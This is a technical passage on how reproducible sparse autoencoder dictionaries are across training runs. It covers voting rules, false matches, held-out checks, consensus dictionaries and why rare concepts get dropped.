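Training on one H100 GPU took 11 hours for one Gemma SAE, 60 for the larger SAE, 89 for eight bagged SAEs and 125 for eight boosted ones. Bagged SAEs can train in parallel on eight GPUs, but boosted ones have to train one after another. Running the finished ensemble on the same activations took about five times as long as running one SAE.

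### Five runs and the list of 100 concepts

The earlier example shows what combining runs could do to coverage. It has 60 concepts with a presence probability of 0.95, 25 with 0.5 and 15 with 0.05. With five independent runs, a researcher can count a concept as found if at least $r$ of them contain it. A concept with presence probability $p$ passes this rule with probability

$$\sum_{j=r}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^j(1-p)^{5-j}.$$

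Setting $r = 1$ gives the union, which is also what a bagged ensemble contains. A majority vote means $r = 3$, and unanimity means $r = 5$. The table assumes that concepts are found independently of each other. Its last column gives the number of concepts on which two separate sets of runs would disagree.

| Rule | Average number found | Standard deviation | Expected disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
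| One run | 70 | 3.1 | 19.6 |
| Any of five runs | 88 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| At least two of five | 81 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| At least three of five | 72 | 2.5 | 12.7 |
| All five | 47 | 3.4 | 22.5 |

Requiring all five runs to agree makes coverage vary more than it does with a single run. A concept that each run finds with probability 0.95 is found by all five only 77% of the time ($0.95^5$), so 60 concepts that were reliable in a single run become uncertain under this rule.

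A majority vote gives consistent results for concepts that are nearly always or nearly never found. The 25 concepts with even odds still pass the vote half the time, however many runs are added, and they account for 12.5 of the 12.7 disagreements. When the odds are close to even, adding runs helps, but slowly. For example, a majority vote of five runs finds a concept with a presence probability of 0.6 only 68% of the time.

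The union is steadiest here because few of the listed concepts have $p$ near 0.13, where the union is about equally likely to include or miss a concept. That point is 0.5 for a majority and about 0.87 for unanimity. On a list made up mostly of concepts with $p$ around 0.13, the union would be the least predictable of the three.

The union also protects best against bad runs. If the 25 even-odds concepts always appear or disappear together, the standard deviation of coverage is 12.6 for one run, 12.5 for a majority vote and 4.6 for the union. The union's is lower because it misses the group only if all five runs miss it.

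All these numbers follow from the model and the invented probabilities. Testing them would require several separate sets of runs and a labelled list. The 96 GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained would make 19 sets of five.

A union's coverage can only grow as runs are added, so 88% coverage from five runs isn't evidence of a better training method than 70% from one run.

### False matches

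With more latents, there are more chances for one to pass the presence rule by luck. Suppose a concept has no real detector in any run, but in each run there is a 2% chance that some latent passes anyway. Over five independent runs, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - 0.98^5 = 9.6\%.$$

With eight runs, the false-match rate is 15%. In the example, an average of 12 concepts are missing from all five runs, so about one of them would wrongly count as found. Requiring two of the five runs to agree reduces the false-match rate from 9.6% to 0.4%. According to the table above, this loses about seven concepts and hardly increases the variation, so it is a reasonable compromise when false matches are a concern.

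Voting removes only false matches that differ between runs. If a latent for Paris appears in every run, and all the test sentences about the Eiffel Tower also mention Paris, the latent will be mistaken for an Eiffel Tower detector every time. Repeating the training can't reveal this error, because it comes from the test data.

A held-out check filters out most latents that pass by luck. The researcher picks the best latent for each concept on one part of the labelled data and requires it to pass again on another part. With many thousands of latents to choose from, one may pass on the first part by luck, but that same latent is very unlikely to pass by luck again on the second. The check can also reject real detectors of rare concepts, because few examples make the measured F1 noisy. A latent that catches 75% of a concept's occurrences and never fires elsewhere has a true F1 of 0.86. With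 a cut-off of 0.8, it would fail about 22% of the time on ten positive examples, and about 3% of the time on 100.

Held-out data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem with the Paris latent, however, because its association with the tower would still be there. Klotz and colleagues ran a stricter test on images, using an image generator to change one attribute of a photograph, such as a bird's breast from solid to spotted, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. Only a latent that detects spots, rather than something correlated with them, should switch on. Untrained SAEs scored almost zero on this test.

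The results also give a reason to be careful with pooled dictionaries. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, agreement with the labels mostly rose with dictionary size, peaking at 2,048 latents, but performance on the edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. The matched latents in larger dictionaries thus agreed better with the labels but responded less well to the attribute itself. These were single SAEs of different sizes, so an ensemble may behave differently.

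Untrained dictionaries can score well on other measures. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on numerical summaries of satellite images and compared the latents with maps of concepts such as water and cropland. Most latents matched at most one group of concepts, an apparent sign of specificity, but the same was true of an SAE whose decoder stayed frozen at random directions. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) found that random SAEs consistently score higher than trained ones on its geometric measure of coverage, possibly because random directions are more spread out.

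A suitable baseline for a union of five runs is therefore a union of five untrained SAEs of the same size, scored on the same list with the same rule. A single untrained SAE would understate how many matches are due to the size of the pool.

### Building a consensus dictionary

Gerasimov and colleagues combine runs into a dictionary of ordinary size. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Go through the decoder directions of all the source runs in order, and add each one to a pool unless its cosine with a direction already there is at least 0.7.
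2. Estimate the reappearance probability of every direction in the pool from the source runs.
3. Keep the 16,384 directions with the highest probabilities.
4. Use them to initialise a new SAE, and train it for about 2 million tokens, or 0.2% of what an ordinary run gets.

After this brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. A dictionary of directions chosen at random from the pool did almost as well, but one made from the directions with the lowest probabilities did worse than an SAE trained from random weights for the same 2 million tokens. The share of unstable latents in the consensus dictionary fell as the number of source runs grew, and a modest number of runs was enough for stable latents to dominate. Gerasimov and colleagues also reduced instability by instead changing the training loss to give more weight to directions with little variance,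 but this substantially lowered explained variance.

They also compared a consensus dictionary with an ordinary TopK SAE on four SAEBench tests:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Consensus dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 20 latents | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 20 latents | 0.107 | 0.090 |

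Judging by the evaluation noise that Chanin measured on another SAE, only the gain in automatic explanations is clearly larger than chance variation. Single-latent probing, the test closest to measuring coverage, improved by 0.017, which is less than Chanin's minimum reliable difference of 0.035. So the consensus dictionary detected concepts about as well as an ordinary one. The comparison doesn't show whether two consensus dictionaries built from different runs would contain the same concepts.

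The agreement between runs that the selection relies on is probably real. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, none of its latents matched the other dictionary at a cosine of 0.7. But the selection is unreliable with few source runs. With four runs, each latent can reappear in only three others, and a latent with a true probability of 0.5 of reappearing in any given run will appear in all three 12.5% of the time.

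Removing near-copies by decoder direction can discard useful latents. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and yet never fire on the same input. A rule based only on direction would also treat a latent affected by absorption as a copy of an intact one from another run, and might discard the intact one, which is the better detector.

The 0.7 cut-off can also leave duplicates in the pool. Choi and colleagues describe a latent matched across three seeds with cosine similarities of 0.65 and 0.79, whose strongest activations showed the same pattern in all three. The version at 0.65 would enter the pool as a separate latent, and neither version would count as an appearance of the other.

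The number of directions in the pool also depends on the order of the runs. When one latent matches two others that don't match each other, the pool keeps one direction if that latent comes first and two if it comes last. Comparing when latents fire, as well as their directions, would make the pool more reliable. For studies that switch latents off, Li suggests reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the model's output, as well as how many have high cosine similarity.

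### What happens to rare concepts

A consensus dictionary holds a fixed number of latents, chosen because they reappear most often. In the GPT-2 set-up, only about half of a dictionary's latents are stable, so less reproducible ones fill the rest. In the example Gerasimov and colleagues show, the selected latents had reappearance probabilities as low as about 0.3 before the brief training, which then lowered some of the probabilities.

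Suppose that this limit of 0.3 applies to the list of 100 concepts, that each concept is present with the same probability that its detector reappears, and that there are enough source runs to estimate these probabilities well. The consensus dictionary would then always contain the 60 reliable concepts and the 25 with even odds. It would cover 85 concepts, compared with 70 for a single run and 88 for a five-run union, without running any extra latents. It would never contain the other 15, but a single run finds fewer than one of those on average.

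The result is very different for a list of 100 rare concepts. If each had a presence probability of 0.2, a single run would find 20 of them and a union of five runs would find 67. The consensus dictionary would find none every time it was built, so a researcher who relied on repeatability could easily conclude that the model doesn't represent any of these concepts.

This risk is real because latents that fire rarely also tend to reappear less often in other runs. Most of the latents that a consensus dictionary drops may detect only word fragments, but it would also drop the interpretable ones found in a single run. A consensus dictionary is therefore better for studying common concepts than for showing that a rare one is absent. To show absence, researchers would do better to search the discarded latents too and check anything they find on held-out data. Even a large pool of latents will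 miss some concepts, since over a third of each Pythia dictionary was still unique to its run after nine runs.
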